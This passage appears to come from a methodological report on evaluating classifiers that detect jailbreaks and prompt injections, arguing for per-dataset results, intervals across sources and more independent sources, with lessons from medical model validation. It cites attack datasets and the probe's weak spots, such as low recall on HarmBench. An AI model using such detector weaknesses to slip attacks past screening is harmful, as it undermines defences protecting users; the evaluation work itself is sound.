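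Under item 10a, a paper should report the number of clusters at each stage, from the data identified to the data analysed. This matters for classifiers because a developer who tries ten public datasets and publishes results on six could have dropped the four worst. Debray and colleagues write that differences between clusters are not enough reason on their own to exclude any. But Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that poor performance in one cluster could lead researchers to drop it and develop a new model. The two positions are compatible if the researchers still report the result for the dropped cluster and state that the new model is not meant for such data.

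Source-level results can reveal changes that an average hides. *Prompted to Discriminate* reports an AUC for each of nine datasets with malicious items, before and after adding various texts to the end of the prompt. On Llama, one of these texts barely changes the mean AUC, from 0.897 to 0.893, but the AUC on Mosscap falls from 0.828 to 0.634 and the AUCs on two other datasets rise by eight or nine points. Each AUC compares one dataset's malicious items with a shared pool of benign ones, so this method also works for sources with no benign items of their own. Sharing the pool makes the nine AUCs somewhat correlated, because any peculiarity of the pool affects them all.

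When it is unclear which units are independent, authors can report results by prompt cluster and by a finer unit wherever the two differ, as Nadaf does.

### What medicine learned hospital by hospital

Researchers who develop medical prediction models also use leave-one-source-out evaluation, which they call internal-external cross-validation. Their sources are often hospitals, and the number of sources varies as much as in AI safety. Debray and colleagues list example databases that range from five critical care units to 674 general practices.

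A good model can fail in a setting that seems similar. The Wells score, designed for outpatients, estimates whether a patient has a deep vein thrombosis. Among patients already in hospital, it was only slightly better than chance. Debray and colleagues cite a more consistent model, of survival with kidney failure, whose C statistic (the equivalent of the AUC) was between 0.70 and 0.75 in each of ten European countries. Telling these two kinds of model apart requires separate results for each setting.

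A model's ranking may transfer to a new source even when its calibration does not. A model for coronary artery disease had a C statistic of 0.78 to 0.81 at four hospitals, but at two of them its predicted risks were significantly off on average. Such a model still puts patients in roughly the right order, but a fixed cutoff selects too many or too few of them. Safety classifiers have the same problem, so a report that gives only AUCs leaves out how a fixed threshold performs on new sources, which an operator needs to know.

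The AUC also depends on how varied the cases are. A model for patients with brain injuries had a C statistic of 0.740 in the trial used to develop it and 0.779 in another trial. According to further analysis, much of the increase came from the second trial's more varied patients. A safety classifier could have a higher AUC on one source just because its attacks are more blatant or its benign items more obviously harmless.

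Collins and colleagues conclude that performance will vary between places and periods, so no study can show that a model is valid everywhere. They consider it misleading to call a model "validated" just because someone has done a validation study. The same applies to a classifier that has passed a test on held-out datasets.

### A results paragraph for the six attack datasets

A report that gives only a pooled figure might read:

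> On held-out datasets, the probe detects 75.4% of attacks (95% CI 74.8% to 76.0%, n = 23,120).

The calculation is correct, but most readers would take the interval as a range for attacks in general. A better paragraph would be:

> At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's recall was 90.8% on AdvBench (520 items), 42.8% on HarmBench (400), 98.9% on InjecAgent (1,054), 71.4% on LLMail (9,998), 79.4% on Mosscap (10,114) and 55.8% on Yanismiraoui (1,034). For each test, the probe was trained on the other 16 datasets in the collection. The unweighted mean is 73.2%, and the standard deviation between datasets is 21 points. The 95% t interval for mean recall across datasets is 51% to 95% (five degrees of freedom). For one further dataset of the same general kind, the 95% prediction interval is 14% to 100%, and the lowest recall, 42.8%, is an approximate lower bound with 86% confidence. Dropping one dataset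 at a time gives means from 68% (without InjecAgent) to 79% (without HarmBench). Seven combinations of layer and token position, including this one, gave means from 68% to 75%. False positive rates on five benign datasets ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%. The datasets are public and are not a random sample of attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench are closely related, and recall on the two together fell from 71% to 45% when the probe was trained on neither. These ranges do not cover attackers who adapt to the probe.

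This paragraph is about ten times as long as the pooled version, but it requires no new experiments. Fomin published almost everything in it, including the result and item count for every dataset, and the intervals take a few minutes to calculate.

Debray and colleagues recommend that an abstract include the number of clusters and some information about how much performance varies between them. For the probe, one sentence is enough: "Recall averaged 73% over six held-out attack datasets and ranged from 43% to 99%."

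### How many sources to plan for

If a developer wants the t interval for the average source to have a half-width of $h$, and expects a between-source standard deviation of $s$, the number of sources needed is

$$G = \left(\frac{t_{G-1}\,s}{h}\right)^2.$$

The multiplier depends on $G$, so the easiest way to solve for $G$ is to try a few values. With a standard deviation of 21 points, a half-width of 10 points requires about 20 sources, and 5 points requires about 70.

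The next table also varies the number of items per source. It uses the estimates from the six attack datasets, which are 21.1 points for the standard deviation of true recall and 0.159 for the item-level variance $v$.

| Items per source | 6 sources | 12 sources | 24 sources | 48 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
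| 10,000 | 22.1 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 items per source narrows the interval by less than half a point on either side, while going from six to 12 sources narrows it by about nine points. With 48 sources of 20 items each, or 960 items in total, the interval is less than a third as wide as with six sources and 60,000 items in total.

Designers of cluster randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or practices to a treatment, face the same limit. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that a trial with a fixed number of clusters may be unable to detect its target effect, however many people each cluster contains. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example with five clusters in each arm and a true effect of half a standard deviation. If the intraclass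 correlation is above 0.079, the trial cannot have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even with infinitely large clusters. The correlation for the six attack datasets is about 0.22.

New sources cost time, since someone has to find each dataset, check its labels and convert its format. Suppose adding a source costs $c_s$ and labelling an item costs $c_i$. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is smallest with

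$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_i}\cdot\frac{v}{\tau^2}}$$

items per source. The ratio $v/\tau^2$ is 3.6 here. If adding a source costs as much as labelling 100 items, the best number is about 19 items per source, and if it costs as much as labelling 1,000, the best number is about 60.

Twenty malicious items per source are too few if the report will also discuss single sources. At a recall of 75%, the item-level standard error is almost 10 points, so the source with the lowest recall out of 48 may rank last largely by chance. Debray and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it for validating a model. For a classifier, 100 malicious items per source keep the standard error of recall at or below 5 points, and 100 benign items do the same for the false positive rate. Once a source has a few hundred of each, adding another source is more useful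 than adding more items.

These plans depend on an uncertain standard deviation. The six recalls are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 13 to about 50 points, so a test with 20 sources could have a half-width of 6 or 23 points instead of the planned 10. Even if the planned standard deviation is correct, a test with 12 sources will overestimate it by more than 20% about one time in seven, and the interval will be proportionally wider. Qiu suggests planning with a borrowed value and re-estimating it from the new results.

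Comparing two classifiers takes fewer sources. The difference between Fomin's raw and SAE probes has a standard deviation of 10.6 points across sources, so about 20 sources give a half-width of 5 points for the average difference. Extra sources help much less with predicting a classifier's score on the next source, where even 48 leave a half-width of 43 points.

### Where more sources can come from

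Most published tests use a small part of the available public data. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) released JailbreakDB, which contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14, annotated by origin. If all 48 jailbreak sources were independent and recall varied as much between them as it does between the six attack datasets, the half-width for average recall would be about 6 points. The 14 benign sources would give a half-width of about 4 points for the false positive rate, compared with 8 from Fomin's five.

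The true numbers of independent sources are probably smaller, because public jailbreak datasets often include material from one another, and Hong and colleagues expanded some of the material they collected. Prompts based on the same original could therefore carry different source labels. A developer should look for near duplicates across the 48 sources and merge any sources that share templates. The collection is about jailbreaks, so it adds little evidence on injections hidden in emails or tool outputs.

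Developers can also get more held-out results from the datasets they already have. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) trains a detector on nine datasets and tests it on five others. Holding out each of the 14 in turn would give 14 results instead of five, and for the same standard deviation the t interval would be less than half as wide. However, this would evaluate the training recipe rather than the finished detector. The paper also measures how much the text of each dataset differs from the others, which is a useful check before counting them as separate. Anyone combining its datasets with Fomin's would also need to check for overlap, since each collection includes a prompt-injection dataset from the same uploader, under slightly different names.

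Benign sources are easier to add than attack sources. A company that screens text for many customers or departments can treat each one as a source, as medical researchers do with hospitals. These sources also resemble deployment far more closely than public instruction datasets do. New attack sources can come from confirmed incidents and from separately hired teams of testers, provided the teams do not share their prompts.

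### Why splitting a dataset does not help

Randomly splitting each of the six sources into eight parts adds no information about other sources. All eight parts of HarmBench, for example, would have a recall near 43%, because they share whatever makes HarmBench hard for the probe. But counting the 48 parts as separate sources would shrink the t interval for average recall from ±22 points to about ±6, the same as with 48 real sources. If recall is normally distributed across sources, the narrower interval would contain the true average less than half of the time.

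Collins and colleagues object to a milder version of this practice in medicine, where researchers split one dataset at random and call the halves independent. They consider "independent" a misnomer because both halves come from the same source, even though they share no patients.

Splitting a dataset by a meaningful feature is a little better but still does not create new sources. Mosscap has eight difficulty levels, and recall on each would be worth reporting. But all its prompts share one system prompt and one goal, so recall would probably be similar on all eight levels. A single dataset may, however, combine items from many places. If its publisher recorded where each item came from, a developer can count each original source separately, after checking that none is already in the test under another name.
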